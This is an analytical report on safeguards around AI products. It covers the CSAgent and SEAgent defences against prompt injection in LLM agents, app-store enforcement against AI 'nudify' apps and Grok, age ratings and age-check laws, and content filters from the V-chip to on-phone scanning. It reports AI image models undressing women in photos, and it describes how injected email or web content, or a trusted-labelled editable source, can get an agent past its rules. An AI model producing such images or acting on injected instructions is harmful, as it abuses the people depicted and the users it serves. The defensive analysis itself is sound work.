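Before an app reaches users, a language model reads its documentation or code and predicts what people will want to do with the app. For each of these intentions, the model writes rules for when the assistant may use the app's functions. If a user asks to delete a particular file, the rule might require that the assistant delete only that file. If the user asks for a general clean-up, the rule might require that a backup exist. The app's developer can read and correct the rules. When a user makes a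 request, another model matches it to one of the predicted intentions, and a service in the operating system checks the rules for that intention before each action runs.

Writing the rules early makes them more consistent and easier to check. Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same function several times with its randomness set to zero, and the average similarity between the results was only 0.76, where 1 would mean identical. Rules written afresh for each request would therefore differ from one phone to the next, and nobody could check them all. CSAgent's rules are the same for everyone, so one developer's correction reaches every user.

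Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks, but this figure is a geometric mean across three sets of tests, which gives a lot of weight to the best result. They also wrote the attacks themselves in two of the sets. The third set, AgentDojo, came with its own attacks and is more informative. There, CSAgent cut the success rate of attacks from 47.18% to 1.97%, but the share of tasks that the assistant completed while under attack also fell by about a third, from 53.75% to 35.48%. In tasks that involved a workplace chat service, completion fell from about 65% to 18%.

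Most of this loss occurs because many tasks require the assistant to act on information from emails or websites, which the rules treat as untrusted. In the tests, a failed check ended the task. A real product could ask the user to approve the action instead, which would let some of these tasks continue but bring back the prompts that the system was meant to replace. On the other two sets of tests, which involved typed commands and Android apps, CSAgent reduced the work completed by less than 5%. The average loss across all three sets was 9.33%.

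The researchers also had to decide which sources to trust. They trusted the calendar, even though Apple warns developers about the risk from strangers' invitations.

Gong and colleagues offer a proof that CSAgent never lets an unsafe action run. For an action that is safe only in some circumstances, it rests on this definition:

Safe(*f*, *i*, *c*) ⇔ every rule in *P*<sub>*f*</sub>(*i*) holds in *c*

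Here *f* is the action, *i* is the user's intention, *c* is the current situation and *P*<sub>*f*</sub>(*i*) is the set of rules for that action and intention. An action counts as safe if it satisfies its rules, and the system runs only actions that do, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The conclusion holds even if the rules are bad, and Gong and colleagues accept that fully correct and complete rules are unrealistic.

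*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a simpler system that depends less on guessing what the user wants. It uses mandatory access control, a method from military and server security in which an administrator sets rules that the programs they govern can't change. Each of the assistant's tools gets a few fixed labels that record, for example, whether the tool reads or writes, whether its results are personal, and whether outsiders could have tampered with those results. A language model proposes the labels and people check them. SEAgent then tracks information as it moves from tool to tool. One rule blocks the assistant from taking any fairly sensitive action after it has read unverified material from outside.

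No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a second set of tests, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected assistant. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks could still be completed under the rules. On API-Bank, SEAgent got 68.29% of the steps right, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected assistant. On tasks that needed two tools, the score fell from 74% to 50%, though a reworked version of the benchmark showed a smaller drop, from 79% to 71%. Ji and colleagues report that groups of assistants working together reached more of their goals with SEAgent, but they ran those tests without enforcing any rules, so the gain comes from how SEAgent handles memory.

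SEAgent wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks in the reworked benchmark. Both times, the assistant had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix both cases. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also give attackers a way around the rule. A fixed label applies to every page of a site or every message in a mailbox, and many sources contain both trustworthy and untrustworthy material.

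The payslip errand shows how blunt such rules can be. Another of SEAgent's rules forbids the assistant to send an email after it has used a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data. If the mailbox carries that label, the rule will keep the payslips from the accountant as well as the thief. The administrator can change the rule so that SEAgent asks the user, who can refuse, allow the email once, or always allow this pattern. These are almost the same options as on a phone, and "always" carries the same risk. The pattern is a path between tools and doesn't ordinarily include the recipient, so a user who picks "always" after checking the accountant's address would apparently also be approving the next email, whoever it goes to.

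## Do app stores enforce their own rules? AI apps, ratings and age checks

SEAgent's rules apply to an assistant already on the phone. An app store can act earlier by refusing to distribute an app, and both Apple and Google ban some of what AI apps produce. How much those bans protect people depends on whether the stores find the apps that break them.

### What a reviewer can examine

According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must submit a finished version with a working login, turn on any servers the app depends on, and explain features that aren't obvious. Apple forbids hidden features, and developers must describe new features when they submit an update. A reviewer can therefore use the app much as a customer would, but can examine changes only when the developer submits them.

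App review works well when all of an app's behaviour is in the submitted code. But an AI image editor may do little more on the phone than send a photo and a typed request to a server, where a model makes the new picture. After approval, the developer can switch to another model, or the model's provider can loosen its filters, without changing the program that Apple approved. Even if nobody changes anything, a reviewer who tries ten requests learns only how the model handles those ten.

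Apple holds the developer responsible for whatever the server sends back to the app. Its rule for chatbots and other software that isn't part of the submitted program requires a filter for objectionable material, a way for users to report it, and an age restriction on software that exceeds the app's rating. Apple also bans overtly sexual or pornographic material from its store, whether a person or an AI made it.

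In June 2026 Apple tightened a related rule on content that users create. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that when Apple finds banned material in an app, the developer must now remove the material and give Apple a plan for doing better, or risk having the app removed from the store. This makes the developer's duty clearer, but a lot still depends on how thoroughly Apple checks apps.

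Google's rules explicitly ban apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even as a prank, according to *Broken Promises*, a Tech Transparency Project investigation published in January 2026. Since 2024 Google has also required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results from inside the app.

These rules don't reach far beyond the companies' own stores. In the European Union and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces, where Apple applies only some of its guidelines. Developers must still answer the age-rating questions honestly, but the ban on pornography doesn't apply. Apple also suggests the open web to developers whose ideas don't suit its store, and a website that uses AI to undress people in photos doesn't need a store's approval.

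### Two searches for apps that undress people

A "nudify" app uses AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. The Tech Transparency Project, part of the US watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, looked for such apps in both stores in January 2026. It looked again and published its findings in April in *Dangerous by Design*.

The researchers tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her or, with face-swapping apps, to put her face on a naked body. If an app had no free features, they checked whether its home screen offered ready-made effects for showing women naked or barely dressed.

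| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers found the apps | Searches for words such as "nudify", and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | The top ten results for each of seven search terms, plus advertisements and suggested searches |
| Nudify apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 of the 49 apps in the search results |
| Nudify apps on Apple's store | 47 | 18 of the 46 apps in the search results |
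| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Google's removals afterwards | 31 | 7 |
| Apple's removals afterwards | 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the researchers' | 15 |

The January total of 102 counts 38 apps twice because they were in both stores, so the researchers found 64 different apps. Some of these appeared again in April, so adding the two columns would count them twice. The downloads and revenue are estimates from an analytics firm, AppMagic, and cover everyone who ever used these apps, including people who only used them for things like putting a friend's face on a cartoon.

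The researchers also counted apps that produce nothing more revealing than bikini pictures, and some developers deny that this breaks any rule. Kindroid, whose companion app refused to produce a topless picture but produced a bikini picture, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content. A lawyer for another app, Reface, said Google had investigated the app after the January report and confirmed that it complied with every policy.

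A stricter definition would lower the totals, but the researchers found plenty of nudity with little effort. DreamFace, which has more than 10 million downloads, made a video of a woman dancing topless after a two-sentence request. AI Dress Up, an app for trying on clothes, blurred a nude picture and showed an adult-content warning, then revealed the picture when the researchers tapped on it. The app's filter had recognised the nudity, but the developer let users dismiss the warning.

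In April, the researchers tested how people come across these apps by typing their search terms into each store from new accounts and recording the suggestions. When they typed "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw" ("nsfw" means "not safe for work"). Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. About 40% of the apps in the original search results could digitally undress women, but those searches were meant to find such apps, so the figure doesn't describe the stores as a whole.

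Both stores also sold advertising to the apps' developers. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Two of the Google searches produced a strip of dozens of advertised apps. One of them, Magic AI, illustrated its "AI remove clothes" effect by showing the same woman dressed and naked.

Neither Apple nor Google commented to the researchers in January. Apple told CNBC that it had removed some apps and warned the developers of others, while Google said it had suspended several and then removed more within hours. In April, a Google spokesperson said the company investigates when people report violations, and Apple declined to comment. Neither company explained how the apps had passed review or what it does with the money they bring in.

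Some developers changed their apps after the January report. Tech Transparency Project found that by the spring, DreamFace no longer produced nudes. Collart, which had made a video of a woman undressing in the street, refused a similar request, and its developer said it had been adding checks on requests and results. Both apps would still put a woman in a bikini. These changes may have protected more people than removing the apps would have. An app removed from a store normally stays on the phones that already have it, but a filter on the developer's server applies to every user at once.

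### What stopped Grok from undressing people

In January 2026, users of the social network X repeatedly asked Grok, the built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. British, European and Californian authorities opened investigations, and Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Three US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app from their stores.

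Both apps stayed in both stores. MacRumors reports that Apple has threatened to remove apps like Grok under its rule on user content, so Apple may have privately pressed the company.

X itself first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but not what those people could make. Later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people to put them in revealing clothes. When Tech Transparency Project ran tests for its April report, the Grok apps on both iPhone and Android refused to undress women in uploaded photos. Nobody published a count of the pictures before and after, but these refusals suggest that the editing restriction worked, since limiting Grok to subscribers would not have produced them.

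The same tests included an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, made by a developer in Tokyo. The app told users that xAI might process their pictures. It showed a woman topless when the researchers asked it to. The developer said they had not known Grok could produce such extreme content. They then renamed the app, tightened its moderation settings and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+, but kept using Grok.

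So a fix in xAI's own apps had not reached at least one other app built on its model. Either xAI had added the protection to its own products rather than to the model, or it let other developers relax it. The argument for putting safeguards in the model depends on one fix reaching every product, but here each app's developer still had to set the filter.

The stores' power to remove Grok may still have helped. When X changed Grok, regulators were investigating, Indonesia had blocked it, and Apple may have been threatening to remove it. Outsiders can't tell which of these persuaded the company. Removing the apps would have achieved less than the senators might have hoped, because people can also use X and Grok in a web browser.

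### Why the stores miss these apps

One explanation is that reviewers can't see what a model will produce. This is plausible for Uncensored AI, where the result surprised the developer, and for AI Dress Up, since a reviewer has no particular reason to ask a clothing app for a nude torso. It is much less plausible for Magic AI and Bodiva, which showed nudity without a clever prompt. Magic AI displayed naked women soon after it opened, and Bodiva undressed a woman when the researchers tapped an effect called "Show Off Body".

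The developers could have added those effects after approval, so the reviewers may never have seen them. But Google was carrying ads for Magic AI, and its staff could have found the app as the researchers did, by searching Google's store for "AI NSFW". The difficulty of predicting a model's output explains why some of these apps passed review, but not why so many remained available.

Another explanation is money. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), the press release about the January findings, accuses both companies of profiting directly from the apps. The companies take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app, and they also earn money from the advertisements. But even at the full 30%, two of the world's richest companies would share about $35 million in commission on $117 million, over the lifetimes of 64 apps. Neither seems likely to knowingly accept a scandal about sexual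 images for that amount. After the researchers gave them a list in January, each company removed more than half of the apps on it.

Commission could still affect enforcement indirectly. Searching the store for bad apps costs money, and removing them reduces income, so the search is easy to underfund. Google said in April that it responds to reports, but a small nonprofit had to supply them. The evidence fits neglect better than a deliberate choice to protect revenue, although neglect also benefits the company financially.

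Apple and Google both publish large totals of rejected apps, but these don't settle whether the stores enforce their rules, because they leave out the rule-breaking apps that reviewers missed. Knowing how many approved image apps fail a simple test six months later would be more useful, and the stores could find out by repeating the researchers' method on a random sample.

### Ratings that developers give themselves

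Of the nudify apps that the researchers found in April, 31 were rated suitable for minors. In January, DreamFace had an age rating of 9 and up on Apple's store, and Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that some of the apps found that month were rated 4+. RemakeFace, whose iPhone and Android versions both put a clothed woman's face on a half-naked body, was rated for ages 17 and up on Apple's store and for everyone on Google's.

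These ratings depend largely on what developers say about their apps. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* explains that Apple generates each rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and the parental controls on a child's phone then use that rating. Google told the researchers that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. A parent who blocks everything above 12+ is therefore trusting thousands of developers to have described their apps accurately.

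App stores had trouble rating chatbots early on. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) reported that Apple appeared to want a 17+ rating for an app with features like ChatGPT's. The app's developer, Blix, complained that other apps advertising such features faced no such limit. Microsoft's Bing app, which used ChatGPT's technology, was rated 17+ on Apple's store but had no such rating on Google's. Rating every chatbot for adults avoids the need to predict what each one will write, but it would also keep children from using homework tutors made for them.

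Apple has since asked developers about particular features instead. In the summer of 2025 it introduced the ratings 13+, 16+ and 18+. It also told developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they report how often sensitive material appears in their apps, according to 9to5Mac. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer the new questions, after which Apple would block updates to their apps until they did.

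In November 2026 Apple added a question about companions. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that developers must declare any dating features, including a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. An app with such a feature is rated 18+, even if the feature is only a small part of it. Rechsteiner (2026) writes in *App Store* that Apple wants ratings to reflect what apps actually do and to comply with local rules. Developers could declare these features from 16 November, and all must do so by 12 January 2027. Apple has not said how it will rate companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika.

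This question should be easier to enforce than a rule about everything a model might write, because a reviewer can usually see whether an app sells a virtual girlfriend. But a general chatbot may become romantic if a lonely teenager steers it that way, and its developer could truthfully answer that the app has no companion. The question also wouldn't change the rating of a companion that is only ever a friend, even though such a companion can respond badly to a suicidal user.

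The rule may also discourage developers from using a better safeguard, which is to offer romantic role-play only to users they have checked are adults and give teenagers a version without it. Any romantic feature makes the whole app 18+, so a developer that did this would apparently get the same rating as one that offers romance to everybody, and would have less reason to build the separate version.

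### Laws that make stores and phones pass on a user's age

An 18+ rating protects a child only if the phone or the store has a record that the user is a child. In 2025 Texas, Utah and Louisiana passed laws that require app stores to check users' ages. Under the Texas App Store Accountability Act, a store must verify the age of anyone who opens an account and put them in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. The store then tells the app's developer which band the user is in and whether a parent agreed. The Utah and Louisiana laws work similarly.

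California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also passed in 2025, takes a lighter approach. It requires the operating system to ask for the user's age or birth date when somebody sets up the device. The phone then sends each app a signal showing which of the same four age bands the user is in. The law doesn't require users to show an identity document or parents to approve each download. But it treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

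A federal district judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025 as unconstitutional. In May 2026 an appeals court suspended that ruling and said that Texas would probably succeed in showing that the judge was wrong, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito of the Supreme Court refused two requests to block the law again, in one-sentence orders, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports. Texas can therefore enforce the law for now, but the constitutional question is still open. The lawsuits continue in the lower courts, according to Totenberg and Martin (2026) in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*.

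The plaintiffs, who include a technology trade group and a student organisation, argue that the law restricts speech that the US Constitution protects, such as news and educational material. A sixteen-year-old in Texas needs a parent's permission to install most apps, whatever they contain. The state's lawyers reply that a child with a phone can otherwise agree to the sale of personal data and see almost anything without a parent finding out.

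Even if the law survives, it relies on parents to read and think about every request, something phone users have long done badly. A teenager who installs forty apps will generate forty requests. The parent will also be judging each app partly by its rating, which may be wrong. If Texas had been enforcing the law in January, a parent whose child wanted DreamFace would have seen an app for making talking avatars and dance videos, rated 9+.

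### What an age signal changes in a conversation

Suppose a fourteen-year-old opens a companion app and the phone sends the app the user's age band, 13 to 15. The app can switch off romantic role-play, add instructions for younger users to the system prompt, and make its classifier for suicidal messages more sensitive. If the app runs on another company's model, it can pass the age band to that company, which can then apply stricter filters too.

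The phone cannot control how an app uses the age signal. In Winecoff and Cooper's terms, the platform has assessed the user's age and communicated it, but the app still has to act. If an app requests the signal and ignores it, the conversation will be the same as it would have been without the signal. A regulator could punish the developer afterwards, but only if someone notices the failure.

The age signal will sometimes be wrong, because a parent may enter a false birth date to avoid arguments about games or hand down an old phone without changing the account. Stricter checks like those Texas requires should reduce false birth dates but won't help with hand-me-down phones.

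A correct age signal also gives the app no information about what the user needs at that moment. The signal is the same whether a fourteen-year-old asks about fractions or writes that they want to die, so the app still has to detect the second message itself. An app that relies too heavily on the signal could even leave adults less safe by switching off protections for anyone over 18, since a nineteen-year-old in a crisis needs the helpline number as much as a seventeen-year-old does.

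Age checks on nudify apps miss most of the harm because they cover only the user, while the victim is the person in the photo. An adult who passes every check can still upload a picture of a colleague or a child. The checks might, however, stop some schoolchildren from making naked pictures of their classmates, which would be worth doing.

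## Can a general filter judge content? The record from the V-chip to scanning on phones

An age signal gives an app its user's approximate age, but no information about what is on the screen. A content filter examines the picture, programme or web page itself and blocks anything unsuitable under its rules, whichever company it came from. Families and schools have used such general filters since the 1990s, so there is a long record of who switched them on, what they missed and what they blocked by mistake.

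### A chip in the television

The V-chip reads a rating code sent with a television programme and blocks the programme if its rating is above the limit a parent has set. Congress required the chip in a 1996 law. Every new American set with a screen of 13 inches or more has had to include one since January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011).

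The V-chip only compares rating codes, which broadcasters, cable networks and producers assign to their own programmes. The ratings run from TV-Y for all children to TV-MA for adults, and can include letters for violence, sex or strong language. News, sport and advertising aren't rated, as the industry's trade groups, the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA, explain in their *Joint Comments* (2026). Even if a parent blocks all violent programmes, the chip will still let through the evening news and trailers for horror films.

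Few parents used the V-chip. For *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, Jordan and Woodard (2003) gave 110 Philadelphia families a television with the chip and visited them a year later, without telling them what the study was about. Nine families (8%) had the chip switched on. Another 24 had tried it, ten of whom couldn't get it to work, and 77 had never touched it. The researchers had shown about half the mothers how to program the chip and what the ratings meant, which raised the share who tried it from 23% to 36%. To set it up, parents had to get through at least five menus and then lock their choice with a password. Several families missed the last step and didn't know their chip was doing nothing.

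The national figures were similar. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reported that 7% of parents were using the chip and that over half of those who owned one didn't know it. By 2007 use had risen to 15%.

Jordan and Woodard also set up the V-chip for 28 families and asked them to leave it on for a month. Most of the mothers liked it, and 16 said they would very likely keep using it, so the setup had been a large part of the problem. But the children's viewing changed little, because most parents blocked only programmes for older teenagers or adults. A determined child could also watch in another room, since the average family had four televisions.

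Whoever controls the ratings controls what the chip blocks. The 1996 law ruled out ratings based on political or religious content. In April the FCC (2026), the US broadcasting regulator, asked whether children's programmes that discuss gender identity should carry a different rating or a label. The trade groups replied that the FCC's power to set ratings lapsed in 1998 and that government involvement would raise free-speech problems. If the ratings changed, millions of televisions could start blocking a new subject without any change to the chip.

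### Schools and libraries

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires American schools and libraries to block obscene or harmful images if they want federal discounts on internet access. Schools usually buy a filter from a company that sorts websites into categories, and each school district chooses which categories to block.

A 2002 study for the Kaiser Family Foundation found that those choices matter more than the quality of the software. For *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated teenagers' searches to collect 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. They then tested seven filters on the sites, with these average results.

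| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

In this sample, moving from the loosest setting to the strictest would block about 21 more pornographic sites and about 560 more health sites. Even the loosest setting blocked roughly one in ten health sites returned by some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay". Paul Resnick told PBS (2002) that schools and libraries should choose their settings through a "public and open process".

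Many school districts later chose broad filter settings with little transparency. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) draws on records from 16 districts. Filtering companies treat their site lists as trade secrets, so officials often picked categories without knowing everything in them. In ten of the districts, students could not appeal a block.

The Rockwood school district in Missouri blocked its elementary and middle school pupils from the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention resources to LGBTQ young people. The site fell into a category called "human sexuality". The same filter let pupils read sites that oppose LGBTQ rights. An eighth-grade teacher had a poster about the Trevor Project on her classroom wall, but her pupils couldn't open its website on the school's network.

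The filters in these 16 districts logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month, but that total includes advertisements and other unimportant parts of pages. Pornography wasn't among the ten most-blocked categories in any district that shared that list, perhaps only because pupils rarely look for it at school and often try to play games. The journalists picked many of the districts because they had been in the news for banning library books, so schools elsewhere may filter less.

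The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports on a nationally representative survey in which about 70% of both teachers and students said filters got in the way of schoolwork. Three-quarters of teachers said students used workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet.

### British households

In July 2013 the British government announced an agreement with the country's four largest internet providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media. Each would offer new customers a filter in its own network, covering every device on the home connection. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* describes a "pre-ticked" choice that customers couldn't avoid, so anyone who clicked straight through would get the filter.

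Most customers unticked the box that turned on the filter. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’* puts take-up among new customers in 2014 at 4% at Virgin, 5% at BT, 8% at Sky and 36% at TalkTalk, which had offered a similar filter since 2011. By June 2015, take-up among new and existing customers was 6% at BT, 12.4% at Virgin, 14% at TalkTalk and 30–40% at Sky, according to the broadband news site ISPreview.

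Sky's figure was probably so high because it switched the filter on for customers who never answered the question. A ticked box shown to an attentive customer seems to be a much weaker default than a filter that comes on automatically. These percentages also include homes without children. In 2017, 37% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 used a network filter, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017).

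The providers' categories were as broad as the schools'. Silicon UK reports that the "adult content" label covered pornography, drugs, file sharing and resources on suicide and self-harm. In *ORG's Blocked project finds almost 1 in 5 sites are blocked*, the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group report testing over 100,000 sites and finding that more than 19,000 were blocked by at least one provider. Many of those sites may have been pornographic, so the figure isn't an error rate. But the people affected by the filters included a Porsche broker and a mother looking for an article on care after pregnancy, and the providers often disagreed about the same site.

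Providers pointed out that few website owners complained, but Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* says most owners never suspect that a filter is blocking their sites. An app developer whose chatbot stopped responding on some customers' phones would be in the same position.

### Did home filters protect teenagers?

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) compared teenagers in homes with and without filters. Its first analysis used 2010 interviews with 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, in 25 mostly EU countries. About 23% of the children in unfiltered homes had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with about 16% in filtered homes. If the filters caused that difference, 15 households would have to use one to keep one more child from seeing any such images.

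Przybylski and Nash decided beforehand that filters would count as practically useful if fewer than ten households had to use one to protect one child, a threshold borrowed from medicine. This seems strict for something that costs a family almost nothing. A larger doubt is whether filters caused any of the difference between homes with and without them. Parents of eleven-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of sixteen-year-olds, and the eleven-year-olds were far less likely to have seen sexual images (7.5% against 35.4%). The comparison didn't adjust for age, so the difference is probably due in part to the children in filtered homes being younger.

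The second study covered 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, each with a parent, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. With such a narrow age range, age could hardly distort the result, and the gap disappeared. In homes with and without filters, 39% of teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months. Teenagers in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography, 14% against 7%. Parents may have installed the filter after discovering a problem, and a survey like this can't show which came first.

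A filter could also work perfectly at home without changing these numbers, because the teenagers reported what they had seen anywhere, including on a friend's phone. *Parents' Survey* (Chestnut, 2025) reports a poll of 1,001 American parents who use filters, commissioned by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants policies beyond filtering. About a third said their child had access to unfiltered devices outside the home, and 18% said their child could switch the filter off or get around it. These are parents' guesses, and their children may well know more. A filter built into the child's phone would at least go with the child to a friend's house, unlike a filter in the home network.

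### Apple's plan to check photos

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would look for known photographs of child abuse. Some online storage services already did this on their servers. Apple proposed to do the matching on the phone, for photos being uploaded to its storage service, iCloud Photos.

The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code designed to stay the same if somebody resized the picture or slightly changed its colours. It would compare the hash with a list made from abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified, and attach the encrypted result, which the phone couldn't read, to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results for an account only after about thirty matches. Apple's staff would then look at the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the US clearing house for such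 cases. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

This design avoided the worst difficulty of the school filters, having to judge a user's purpose, because a copy of a known abuse image is illegal whatever its owner wants it for. But it would miss every image that wasn't on the list, including any that an abuser had just taken.

Security researchers objected mainly that the phone would search for whatever the list contained. Nobody can tell from a hash whether it came from an abuse image or a photo of a protest, and the phone's owner couldn't inspect the list. In October 2021, fourteen researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that governments would demand searches for other material once phones could search private files, and that abusers would find ways to evade the check. Apple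 had promised to use only hashes that at least two organisations in different countries had supplied, and to refuse any government that asked for more. The first promise would make it hard for one organisation to add a political image, but if a country passed a law requiring wider searches, Apple couldn't keep the second and still sell phones there.

Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of the hashing software from the iPhone's existing code and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple answered that this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures.

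Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as critics of the plan had argued.

### Warnings that stay on the phone

Apple kept a second feature that it had announced on the same day in 2021, called Communication Safety. It uses a classifier on the child's phone to detect nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send in Messages. It blurs the picture, warns the child and offers ways to get help. In the version Apple released that December, the child could still choose to view or send the picture. Apple doesn't receive the picture or learn that the phone detected nudity.

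The original design would also have notified the parents of children under 13. Critics pointed out that this could endanger some children, for instance by revealing to a hostile parent that a child was gay, and Apple removed the notification before release.

Because this is a classifier, it can recognise a photo that nobody has seen before. It will also make mistakes that a list of known images wouldn't, such as flagging a statue or a baby in the bath. After a mistake, the child only has to tap the screen. Under the 2021 plan, a mistake could have led to a closed account and a report, which is why Apple wanted thirty matches and a human check before acting.

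Apple has since extended the warnings to more of its own features and switched them on by default for children. It also lets other developers use the same classifier, but they have to add it to their apps themselves. A messaging app or image generator without it will show the picture unblurred. So in other companies' apps the classifier works like an app safeguard, even though Apple owns the operating system.

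### The British demand

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images and threatened to change the law if they didn't, according to South China Morning Post's *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026). On 9 September the government of his successor, Andy Burnham, said in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) that the companies had made progress but not enough, and that it would prepare legislation.

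The government cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that handles reports of abuse images. In 2024, 91% of those reports involved pictures or videos that children had made of themselves, often because somebody had groomed or blackmailed them. A list of known images can't stop a child from taking a new one, so the government wants phones to recognise nudity itself.

| | Apple's 2021 plan | Apple's nudity warnings | British proposal |
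|---|---|---|---|
| What the phone looks for | Copies of known abuse images | Any nudity | Any nudity |
| Where | Photos going to iCloud | Some Apple features, and apps that add the check | Every feature, including the camera and all other apps |
| Whose phones | Anyone who uses iCloud Photos | Children's by default; adults can opt in | Everyone's, until an adult proves their age |
| What happens | Apple reviews and reports the account after about thirty matches | A blurred picture and a warning | The phone blocks the picture |
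| Status | Abandoned in 2022 | In use since 2021 | Legislation in preparation in September 2026 |

Under the British proposal, protection would be on by default, so parents wouldn't have to do anything, let alone get through the five menus that stopped families in Philadelphia. It would also cover apps whose makers have added no protection of their own.

The government says it should be "impossible" for a child to take, send or see a nude picture, but no classifier catches everything. A company that had to get as close as it could would set the threshold for blocking very low. Judging by the 2002 study, that might add a few correct blocks and a great many wrong ones. Some of the wrong blocks could affect a teenager reading about breast cancer or puberty. Adults who don't want to prove their age would face the same mistakes.

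Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that child-safety groups support the plan and privacy experts have warned about scanning. The government's stated principles don't require the phone to report anyone, so the proposal lacks the part of Apple's 2021 plan that could have led to a false accusation. But the phone would have to examine pictures in every app, including those in encrypted messages after it had decrypted them. A later law could then change what the phone looks for or require reporting, and either change would take much less engineering work than Apple faced in 2021.

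In its September announcement, the government set no date for a bill beyond "as soon as possible" and said it would reconsider if the companies acted on their own. It was also exploring whether to require the apps children use to prevent nudity themselves. Apple released iOS 27 five days later, so the proposal didn't bind that release. The government acknowledged commitments from Apple and Google but didn't list them, so it's hard to tell how far short they fell.

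### A nude picture made by an app

Suppose a fourteen-year-old uploads a photo of a classmate to a nudify app. A British-style filter would block the result whichever model produced it, even if the pupil used a website instead. It would also have covered the Tokyo developer's app that kept producing nudes with Grok after xAI restricted its own products. The filter doesn't need much information about purpose, because a fourteen-year-old rarely has a good reason to make such a picture.

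But the filter has nothing to block until the app's server sends back the nude version, because the photo that leaves the phone shows a clothed girl. By then the picture exists on the server, and the pupil may be able to open it on an unfiltered laptop. Only a safeguard in the model or the app can prevent anyone from making it. The filter would also allow the bikini pictures that caused much of the outcry over Grok, unless the filter's makers widened the category to include swimwear, which would also block ordinary holiday photos.

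The filter would turn off once an adult owner proved their age. It couldn't sensibly stay on, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Even a picture of a child can be innocent. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and Google closed his account and didn't restore it even after the police cleared him. Google ran that check on its servers, but a classifier on the phone would have had the same pictures and no more information about the doctor.

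### A conversation about suicide

Purpose matters far more when a teenager talks to a chatbot about suicide, because the chatbot may be encouraging suicide or talking the teenager out of it, and the two conversations share most of their vocabulary. School districts and British internet providers faced a simpler version of this problem and often blocked the whole subject, including sites run by people trying to help.

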